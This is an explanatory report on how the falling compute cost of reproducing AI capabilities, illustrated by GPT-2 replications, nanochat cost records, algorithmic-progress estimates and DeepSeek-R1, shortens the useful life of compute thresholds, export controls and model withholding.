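# How the Falling Compute Cost of AI Capabilities Limits the Life of Control Measures

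## Why a capability gets cheaper to reproduce, with GPT-2 as the example

Training an AI system takes a great deal of computation, but each year developers need less of it to reach any given level of ability, and each unit costs less. This matters for AI policy because many of the measures that governments and companies use to control AI depend, openly or not, on the cost staying high. Some laws impose duties on the developer of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Export controls on chips are based on the idea that a country with few advanced chips cannot build the strongest systems. A company that keeps a dangerous model to itself, or limits it to approved customers, is relying on nobody else building an equally capable one soon.

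All of these measures become less effective as the cost falls. A measure's remaining useful life is the time left before the wrong people can get the capability anyway or the law stops covering the models it was meant to cover.

GPT-2 is a small-scale example of this process. OpenAI built the language model in 2019 and at first withheld it because it feared misuse. By 2026, anyone with a credit card could train an equally capable model in about two hours for under $50.

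### Two causes that multiply

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer gradually adjusts as it processes text. Each adjustment requires additions and multiplications, known as floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. Training a model as capable as GPT-2 now takes about 4 × 10^19 operations, a 4 followed by nineteen zeros. GPT-4, from 2023, was the first model whose training compute passed 10^25 operations.

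The cost of training a model to a given level is the number of operations multiplied by the price of each operation, and both have been falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute these declines to separate causes. One is hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, which has doubled about every two years for the chips used in machine learning. The other is algorithmic progress, which reduces the number of operations a developer needs. This term covers better training data as well as better algorithms, and an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, argues that data may account for most of this progress.

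The compute cost of reproducing a capability is the number of operations required times the price of each operation, so savings on the two multiply. If a dollar buys twice as many operations and the capability takes half as many to reproduce, the cost falls to a quarter.

Image recognition gives a check on this. Every nine months between 2012 and 2022, better methods halved the compute needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. Over four years, that reduces the compute needed about 40-fold. Hardware also delivers twice as much compute per dollar every two years, a further factor of four, so the price of reaching that accuracy should have fallen about 160-fold. Pilz and colleagues cite figures showing that it fell more than 200-fold, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The estimate is close enough to suggest that better methods and cheaper hardware explain most of the fall.

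### Who gains from the fall

Cheaper training has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more people can reach an old capability. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance, so the people who were already ahead can get something better. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) first separated the two in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, for systems that learn from less data, and Pilz and colleagues extended the distinction to compute.

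Pilz and colleagues illustrate them with three actors. A large compute investor spends heavily to push the frontier forward. A secondary actor, such as a company that builds AI into its products, has a decent budget but doesn't aim to lead. The third actor is an individual or a small academic group. Each spends the same amount every year. Capability X appears once a model reaches a certain level of performance, and at the start none of the three can afford it. After one round of efficiency gains, only the large investor has X. After a second round, the secondary actor can also train a model with X, and after a third, so can the third actor. By then the large investor has moved well past X and may have found a new capability that only it can build.

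For a measure meant to contain X, the relevant period runs from when the large investor attains X to when the actor the measure was supposed to stop attains it.

The illustration is simplified, and a more realistic account could lengthen or shorten that interval. Leaders increase their spending over time, which widens their lead. AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. Leaders also share less than they did. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4, so followers now have to rediscover some of the methods or wait for them to leak. The interval shortens if a leader publishes its model or a thief steals it, because a follower can then use the model without paying to train it. It also shortens on tasks where performance has a ceiling, because followers catch up once the best system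 can no longer improve. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

How much protection the leaders' advantage provides depends on the type of harm. In software security, a company with a better model can find and repair flaws before others exploit them with weaker models, so its lead keeps some protective value even after the capability has spread. Biology may be different. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one. Where attackers have that kind of advantage, the access effect is nearly all that matters, and a measure that delays access provides little beyond extra time.

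A compute threshold can miss models it was meant to catch (under-inclusion) or catch models it was not meant to catch (over-inclusion). The two causes of falling cost push towards different errors. Algorithmic progress produces under-inclusion, because a model with the same ability now needs fewer operations and falls below the threshold. Cheaper hardware does not change the number of operations, but it lets developers with ordinary budgets afford training runs above the threshold, so it tends towards over-inclusion, as does rising investment.

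A compute threshold misses some potentially dangerous models from the day it is set, even if the compute needed for a given capability never falls. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth as many as GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Specialised tools of this kind could help someone design a biological weapon, but any threshold set for large language models would be far too high to cover them.

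### Training, adapting and running

The costs discussed so far are for training a model from scratch, which an actor who wants a capability may not have to do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) distinguishes three activities in discussing which computers an international agreement would have to monitor, and the same distinction can be applied to costs.

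Training a model from scratch, or pre-training, usually takes the most compute. This helps regulators because large runs need many chips, which are hard to hide. Adapting an existing model, through fine-tuning or other post-training, means training it a while longer on material chosen for some purpose. The compute needed for adaptation is what matters when a model is generally capable but cannot yet do a particular dangerous task. Running a finished model, or inference, takes even less compute for a single user, and a laptop is enough for small models.

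Publishing a model's weights removes the cost of training for everyone else. Anyone who downloads the file has the product of the training run and only needs to adapt it or run it, and the developer cannot take the file back. After that, a threshold on training compute can no longer restrict that capability, because the training run is already over. A government that still wanted to contain the capability would have to monitor adaptation and inference on far more and far smaller machines. Scher and Thiergart consider that much harder than monitoring pre-training, and it is difficult to see how it could work at all for a model that fits on a laptop.

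### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write coherent paragraphs. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company withheld the trained model because of concerns about malicious applications and released a much smaller one.

That first version was 8% of the full size. In May OpenAI began to describe its policy as a "staged release", in which it would publish larger and larger versions up to the full model. According to MIT Technology Review, selected research institutions studied the full model in the meantime. A version about a quarter of the full size followed, then in August one with 774 million parameters, half of the total. OpenAI then planned to publish the full model within a few months unless its partners' findings or actual misuse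 gave it reason to stop. Neither did, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November, nine months after the announcement. Other groups had released larger language models by then, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case of a staged release.

In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size that they had trained themselves with roughly $50,000 of cloud computing. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that delay as a security strategy relies on the model being difficult to replicate, and they set out to show that GPT-2 was not. According to the newsletter article *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, some of which also staged their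 releases.

Few people both knew how to build GPT-2 and had a reason to, and that had protected it more than the expense did. OpenAI's own paper then supplied a good part of the knowledge. Falling prices don't explain the students' success, because six months was too short for prices to move much and the students spent about as much as OpenAI had. Later estimates put OpenAI's cost at $43,000. A control measure can therefore stop working well before falling compute costs would end it.

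The same article reported that OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions then available. Those were the weaker versions, so the finding gives little evidence about whether the delay prevented any malicious use.

### The price since then

After November 2019 nobody needed to train GPT-2 to have it, but people still did so for teaching and for sport, which produced a series of prices. Most of these prices come from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. He first reproduced the full-size model in July 2024, and Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) summarises his account. In October 2025 he released nanochat, a compact program for training small chatbots. The programmer Simon Willison described it at the time in *nanochat* (2025), which also gives the rental price. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's comparison of the January 2026 result with the original. The leaderboard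 in Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) extends the record to 4 March 2026. The only source for a later entry is RepoPilot, an automated summary of the program's code, so the last row below is less certain than the others.

| Date | Hardware | Time | Cost of computing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (OpenAI's original) | 32 Google TPU v3 | 168 hours | about $43,000 | Willison |
| July 2024 | 8 Nvidia H100 | 24 hours | $672 | Best of AI |
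| October 2025 | 8 Nvidia H100 | about 12 hours | about $290 | Willison |
| January 2026 | 8 Nvidia H100 | 3.04 hours | about $73 | Willison |
| 4 March 2026 | 8 Nvidia H100 | 2.02 hours | about $48 | Karpathy |
| 14 March 2026 | 8 Nvidia H100 | 1.65 hours | about $40 at the same hourly rate | RepoPilot |

The 4 March run would have cost about $15 on a cloud provider's spare capacity, which the provider can withdraw at short notice.

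The cost of reproducing GPT-2's capability fell about 600-fold in seven years, from $43,000 to $73. Karpathy calculates this as a 2.5-fold fall each year, which matches the total because 2.5 to the seventh power is about 610. Using the $40 run as the end point gives a rate of about 2.7-fold a year.

Under either of two estimates of hardware progress, the larger part of the fall in cost came from people finding ways to do the job with fewer operations. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys increases about 1.3-fold a year, or about sixfold over seven years. That leaves a factor of roughly 95, or 1.9-fold a year, for better methods and data. If operations per dollar instead double every two years, the rate in Pilz and colleagues, hardware accounts for a factor of about eleven, and methods and data for a little over fifty. The two contributions cannot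 be separated cleanly, though. One of the nanochat records came partly from doing the arithmetic with less precise numbers, a change in method that helps only because newer chips have circuits for it.

The runs since July 2024 are easier to compare because they all used the same type of machine. Training time fell from 24 hours to 1.65, more than fourteenfold in twenty months, without newer hardware. One of the larger steps, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, came from switching to a different set of training text. A parallel contest on the smallest version of GPT-2, also on eight H100s, showed a similar decline. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes in January 2025. The time then stayed at 3 minutes for half a year before dropping to 2 minutes and 20 seconds.

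These bursts are far faster than the trend of 1.9-fold a year. Karpathy said that the code behind the 2024 run was not fully tuned and that its evaluations were not comprehensive, so some of the later gain came from finishing work he had left undone. It also seems that the cost of reproducing an old capability falls fastest when people are trying to lower it, and for most of the years between 2019 and 2024 few people had much reason to try. The shortage of people trying may now matter less. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, mentions speed-ups to nanochat from "autoresearch", in which AI agents look for the improvements.

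The 600-fold figure covers the computing for one successful run, and leaves out salaries, failed attempts and the years of published work that the final recipe draws on. A newcomer gets that recipe free because Karpathy and others put it online, which would not be true of a model whose developer keeps its methods secret. In the 2026 runs, "equal to GPT-2" means scoring higher than GPT-2 on CORE, a combined measure of 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI's worry in 2019 was about convincing text in the wrong hands, which CORE does not measure directly. A contest to reach one score as fast as possible also encourages changes that raise the score more than they raise general ability. The true fall in cost for the capability OpenAI had in mind could therefore be somewhat smaller, though hardly by enough to change the overall conclusion.

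The same material also shows the performance effect. In late 2025, about $1,000 bought a nanochat model with a CORE score of 0.310, compared with 0.257 for GPT-2. In September 2026, *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) reported a score of 0.384 for the same money, from one person's evening project that was finished on rented chips of a newer generation. The access effect also extends to models newer than GPT-2. *Puro-2B* (Chen, 2026) estimates, from a curve fitted to a family of similar runs, that about $4,400 of computing on consumer graphics cards is now enough to match Qwen2-1.5B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024.

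Suppose a legislature had responded to GPT-2 in 2019 by setting a compute threshold at the level of OpenAI's training run. A recent reproduction took 4 × 10^19 operations, and better methods had cut the compute needed by a factor of between fifty and a hundred, so the threshold would have been around 2 to 4 × 10^21. If the law was meant to cover every model that could write as well as GPT-2, it would now miss any trained to that level with current methods, because they need far less compute than the threshold. If it was meant to cover only the most advanced models, it would now cover too many. Chen's largest runs trained a model of about two billion parameters on up to 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which comes to about 1.7 × 10^22 operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is several times the threshold, for a model that cost less than $7,000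 and is nowhere near the frontier.

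## How fast the compute requirement falls

In the GPT-2 example, better methods and data cut the compute needed about 1.9-fold a year. But GPT-2 is small and old, and anyone can look up how to build it. The laws and export controls now in force concern much larger models, so researchers have tried to estimate the rate from many models. For language models, their central estimates run from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The error ranges on the published estimates, which Epoch AI collected in February 2026, run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

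Which of these rates is correct can change a control measure's useful life by years. Suppose a capability takes 10^25 operations today and the actor of concern has enough compute for 10^23. If the requirement falls 3-fold each year, that actor will have enough compute for the capability in a little over four years. At 10-fold it takes two years, and at 20-fold about eighteen months.

Some of the disagreement comes from limited data. Much of the rest comes from researchers measuring different quantities and calling them all "algorithmic progress."

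### Two ways of measuring

If a new method lets a developer match an older model with a third of the operations, the method's compute-equivalent gain is three. To turn such gains into a yearly rate, researchers need each model's release date, training compute and capability. Developers often keep the training compute secret. Capability is hard to compare over time because new models soon do so well on the standard tests, called benchmarks, that the scores no longer distinguish them, so few benchmarks cover a long period.

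One approach is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and plot their compute against their release dates. The slope is the yearly fall. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that they found the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. The later image-recognition figure in the previous section, a halving every nine months, equals 2.5-fold a year, so estimates differ even within one field.

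Aaron Scher applied the same approach to language models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI and measured capability with an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. He estimated a separate rate of decline in the compute requirement for each level of the index. The median rate was 16-fold a year, which halves the requirement every 2.9 months. A mean that weighted the levels subjectively was about 60-fold a year, which halves it every two months. Taking other research into account, Scher expected a decline of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

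A pair of models from Alibaba gives this some support. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, a pace of roughly 40-fold a year. (The newer model writes much longer answers, so it actually costs more to run.)

Trend lines like these often rest on a handful of models, so a single outlier can distort them badly. Epoch AI points out that one of the capability levels in the MIRI analysis implies a 30,000-fold yearly fall in compute. It also notes that GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 a month after Grok 4's release, with about a fifth of the compute. At that monthly rate, the requirement would fall more than 200 million-fold in a year. More likely, xAI used far more compute than the result required. When the first model to reach a level uses compute inefficiently, the next developer appears to make a large advance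 just by being competent. That saving is real for anyone trying to catch up, but it happens only once.

The other approach is to fit an equation that relates compute, time and performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in 2024 with hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell about 3-fold a year, and this became the standard figure. With updated data, the 95% interval for this estimate is 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

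Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the short life of benchmarks by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the test's difficulty, and fitted the curves to 1,324 scores. They then related capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

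Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. The authors estimated k from models of different sizes built to the same recipe. They had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute requirement therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

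Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it greatly changes the estimated fall in compute. With the same yearly rise in b, the k from the Llama 2 family (0.20) gives a fall of about 4.4-fold, and the k from Llama 3.1 (0.12) gives 12-fold. The paper's own estimates also use a separately estimated b for each family, which widens the gap to 4-fold versus 20-fold, with an overall range of 1-fold to 50-fold. The paper treats the Llama 3.1 result as suspect but finds no strong reason to drop it. Drawing lines through the data instead gave a central estimate of 10-fold, with individual results from 2-fold to 400-fold.

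Anson Ho, the lead author of both studies, wrote for Epoch AI in 2026 that his best guess was a 10-fold fall in the compute requirement each year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. This is a judgement about existing evidence, not a new measurement. One of the cases behind it is gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The difference implies a fall of only 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

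| Estimate | Data | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Language models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 179 models on 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI (2025) | Language models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold; 20-fold expected | 2 to 200 (80%) |
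| Epoch AI (2026) | Judgement from the literature | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

### Why the estimates disagree

The highest figures are for catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is instead the improvement that better methods would bring to the leading models if compute stayed the same. Researchers can observe catch-up progress directly, but to measure frontier progress they have to estimate a counterfactual, such as how well 2012 methods would have worked with 2023 compute.

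Catch-up is likely to be faster because a follower knows that the capability can be achieved, may be able to read how, and can often use the leader's model to help train its own. Most control measures are meant to keep an existing capability from spreading, so the speed of catch-up determines how long they last. The familiar 3-fold figure is therefore probably too low for estimating how long they last, even if it is accurate for past pre-training.

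Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, accounts for part of the gap. Epoch AI notes that an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capability of Google's language model BERT and took 3% of the compute. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate for this reason, since they wanted to know how capability depends on a model's own training run. A follower is right to leave out the stronger model's compute, because somebody else has already trained that model. But only developers who can get the stronger model's outputs can save compute this way. Restricting access to a model should therefore slow this kind of catch-up, and a rate measured on publicly available models may be too fast for a capability found only in models that outsiders cannot query.

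Post-training also affects the compute requirement, but the 2024 study left it out, and later studies capture it only in part because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. The largest recent change came from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, an index of the group's research, describes them as an improvement as big, on some benchmarks, as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. One estimate puts the gain at about 10-fold in pre-training compute. However, reasoning models need more compute for each answer, so some of the compute requirement has moved from training to use.

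Developers also tune their models to the benchmarks. If a new model has had more practice at the kind of question in a test, it will match an older model's score with less compute without matching it at everything else. Ho thinks this should lower the estimates only slightly, because much of the improvement carries over to other tasks. It is harder to judge how far it would lower them for a particular dangerous capability, because most such capabilities have no long-running public test.

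Parker Whitfill has raised a more technical objection to the 2024 study. Its equation treated the quality of methods as depending only on the date, although some developers clearly have better methods than others at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, the equation can't separate the effects of the two, and the estimated rate may be too high or too low. According to Epoch AI, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, so the requirement would take nine years to fall threefold. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. A later study by Whitfill and two colleagues nevertheless estimated that the requirement falls 3-fold a year, with an interval from 2-fold to 40-fold.

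A 10-fold fall per year seems a reasonable central estimate for the compute needed to match a recent, publicly available language model, and anything from 2-fold to 50-fold is defensible. A single number is misleading, though, because the gain from a new method can depend on how much compute a developer has.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

An improvement is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the training run. Most estimates assume that improvements are not scale-dependent. Ho and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that the compute requirement might fall faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21, but say they lacked the data to test this.

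Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 2024 study's total, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model and swapped its components one at a time for older versions. Together, the changes they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10-fold. They also surveyed published results for other improvements, which added a further gain of less than 10-fold and left most of the 22,000-fold total unexplained.

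They also found that gains measured separately don't multiply. Based on individual tests, reverting four components of the model should have raised the compute requirement by a factor of 3.43, but reverting them together raised it by a factor of only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T. Combining the gains from a list of published improvements will therefore tend to overstate the total.

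The researchers found the missing part when they varied the size of the training run. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the kind of network most language models used before 2017. A Transformer trained with 10^15 operations performed as well as an LSTM trained with 6.3 times as many. At 3 × 10^16 operations, the LSTM needed 26 times as many to match the Transformer.

This is because the two designs improve at different rates as compute grows. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The paper reports that the rest shrinks in proportion to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is the training compute. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The gain is the ratio between the two amounts,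 so it grows as C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

If the estimate is extended to 2 × 10^23 operations, where the trend among notable models stood in 2025, the total gain over the LSTM is 21,400-fold. The switch to an early form of the Transformer accounts for a factor of 846. Another factor of nearly ten comes from "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. This gain also grows at large scales. Together, the two changes account for 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For 2012 to 2023, the period of the earlier study, the estimated gain is 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year.

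The extrapolation is the weak point because none of the experiments used more than 10^18 operations, and those on LSTMs stayed below 10^17. The result at 10^23 therefore depends on extending a line across at least five powers of ten. In a revised version of the paper, the total for 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold. If the difference between the two exponents is a quarter smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10^16 held fixed, that total becomes 485-fold or 35,860-fold. Few people have studied how best to scale up an LSTM, and better tuning might narrow the gap.

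Other evidence supports the general pattern. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) reports that three improvements that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold in a reduced GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Published results put the Transformer's gain at 10-fold to 50-fold at large scale. Even the exceptions may depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues credit "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word, with a constant 2-fold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains that rise with compute, but their estimates differ, with one giving 7-fold at 10^22 operations and the other 20-fold at 10^20.

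This affects how much we can infer about a control measure from the historical rate. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. In a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts, efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers if mixture of experts gives a constant 2-fold gain.

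Every model that a government or company would now want to contain is a Transformer or something close to it. Someone reproducing GPT-4 saves no compute by using a Transformer instead of an LSTM, because GPT-4 was itself a Transformer. Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues identified therefore doesn't help a follower today. If followers are still cutting the compute requirement 10-fold a year, most of the saving must come from elsewhere, and the obvious candidates are better data, distillation and post-training.

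### What the same methods are worth on a small budget

When gains depend on scale, the size of even a single year's gain depends on how it is measured. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model in 2025 with 10^25 operations. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25 operations and improved methods. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3-fold.

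Now suppose the company uses the 2026 methods with the old amount of compute, 10^25 operations. The resulting model is weaker than the real 2026 model, and the 2025 methods could match it with 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The same methods now give only a 2.5-fold gain, because the first calculation included the extra gain that came from increasing compute.

Davidson is interested in whether AI could improve itself rapidly on a fixed stock of chips. An actor with a small budget faces the related problem of matching the 2025 model with less compute than the company used. If the gain continues to shrink at the same rate for smaller runs, the 2026 methods would do this with about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, a gain of roughly 2.1-fold. This is the relevant figure for a measure meant to contain the 2025 model, because the 3.3-fold gain applies to a capability that didn't exist when the measure began.

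According to Forethought, the 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 shrinks to 155-fold for someone whose compute stays at 10^18 operations. That is about 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. The 1.9-fold rate matches the rate for GPT-2 only by coincidence, since nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM, and GPT-2 was a Transformer from the start.

A rate measured on the largest models will usually be too high for someone working with far less compute, because scale-dependent methods help less at smaller sizes. It may also be too high for the later years of a forecast. As the requirement for an old capability drops from 10^25 operations to 10^24 and then 10^23, followers gain less from these methods, and the fall should slow down. Gundlach and colleagues likewise conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones. However, their experiments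 didn't test better data, which may help small developers more.

### The part played by data

Epoch AI, drawing on Beren Millidge's essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, suggests that data may account for most algorithmic progress. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Developers now filter their text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and pay experts to write more. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Epoch AI also observes that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than methods that need larger training runs.

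Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a direct test, in which experimenters took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained many combinations with up to 10^19 operations and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, newer text cut the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

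Multiplied together, these savings would come to 44-fold. But the newest recipe with the newest text improved on the 2019 pair by only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, so here too the combined saving is smaller than the product of the separate ones. The yearly rate is well below the usual 3-fold, which may be partly because the runs were small. The experiment also left out synthetic data, expert-written data and all post-training, and harder tests might have shown larger gains from different improvements.

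Better training data may help small models most. The experimenters suggest that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text. A large one can absorb almost any text, and heavy filtering would leave too little to train it on. Forethought mentions a paper with a similar finding, in which filtering helped at low compute but eventually did harm as compute grew. If this holds generally, the improvements that favour large developers and those that favour small ones partly offset each other. The cleaned-up text is also often free to download, although the expert-written material that the leading companies buy is not.

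For GPT-2, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) roughly divides the 600-fold fall in cost into the same 6-fold as before for cheaper hardware, 8-fold for better data, 5-fold for better learning methods and 2.5-fold for running the same calculations more efficiently on the chips. These are one self-described non-expert's guesses, chosen to show that the total is plausible. The last improvement saves money without reducing the number of operations. If the breakdown is about right, the number of operations therefore fell about 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year, slightly less than the 1.9 estimated earlier.

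### The price of chips and of running models

Hardware improves more slowly than methods and data. Epoch AI's figure, which the same essay uses, is about 30% a year, the lower of the two rates given earlier. If methods and data cut the operations needed 10-fold a year, cost falls 13-fold once cheaper hardware is included. If they cut operations only 2-fold, cost falls 2.6-fold. In both cases, uncertainty about hardware adds little to the uncertainty about methods.

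Combining hardware and algorithmic progress can count the same gain twice. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that algorithmic progress was running at about 4-fold a year. The essay objects that this rate would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years, and suggests that some of the gain belongs under hardware. For example, if a company buys more chips, the connections between them may become a bottleneck, so that the chips run at only 40% of their theoretical speed instead of 60%. If its engineers then get back to 60%, an outsider who has already counted the extra chips at 60% shouldn't count that recovery again as algorithmic progress. Chip speed doesn't matter for a law with a threshold in operations, because the number of operations is the same at 40% or 60%.

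The cost of using a finished model is falling too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used the prices that companies charged between April 2024 and autumn 2025 to calculate the cost of running whole benchmarks. This is fairer than comparing prices per word, because newer models often write much more to reach an answer. For the models offering the best value, the price of a given score on science and mathematics tests fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. For software engineering, the data cover so few models that the price may not have fallen at all.

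Some of that decline reflects competition between companies. Restricting the analysis to open-weight models should remove this effect, because anyone can offer them as a service and they should therefore sell at close to cost. A decline of about 3-fold a year remained after a further adjustment for cheaper hardware. This is close to the standard estimate for training, but it measures the cost of running models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes it mainly to developers distilling better and better large models into small, cheap ones.

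The price of running a model fell much faster for capabilities that had just appeared. At the highest level of performance on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it dropped 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold at the lowest. Running costs are only indirect evidence about training, but the pattern is consistent with a compute requirement that falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

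Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest models on these tests stayed level or rose, because these models are larger and reason for longer. Testing some models on the software benchmark cost thousands of dollars. An actor who obtains a reasoning model cheaply, or downloads one for free, may therefore still have to pay a lot to use its full capabilities, at least until the price of running it also falls.

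## DeepSeek-R1 and the cheap reasoning models that followed

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 and did not publish its method. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, published an open-weight reasoning model called R1 and explained how it had trained the model. By the end of that month, a mostly academic group had trained a smaller reasoning model in 26 minutes.

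CTV News reports that investors around the world sold technology shares after DeepSeek's releases because they worried that cheaper models would threaten the leading American companies. R1's reasoning training was cheap, but it started from a model that had already cost DeepSeek millions of dollars.

The length of OpenAI's lead depends on which version of o1 is counted. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, o1-preview scored 44.6%, the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024 scored 79.2%, and R1 scored 79.8%. R1 therefore far surpassed o1-preview four months after o1-preview's release, and matched a version of o1 that was about a month old. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain R1's score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, reports that R1 solved 75% of the problems in the 2025 contest, which took place after R1's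 training, while o1 solved 80%.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general language model it released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives V3's size as 671 billion parameters, of which its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, by the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, or a third of the European Union's threshold.

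DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, is scored on them, and is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. A program scored the answers by comparing mathematics answers with the known solution and running computer code against test cases. Answers also scored higher if the reasoning and final answer were in the required places. DeepSeek gave the model no examples of good reasoning at this stage.

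The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), judges each answer against other answers to the same question. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and answer i, with reward r_i, gets an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. GRPO changes the parameters to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. It also limits how far one update can go and how far the model can drift from an earlier copy of itself. PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. GRPO saves memory and compute by doing without it.

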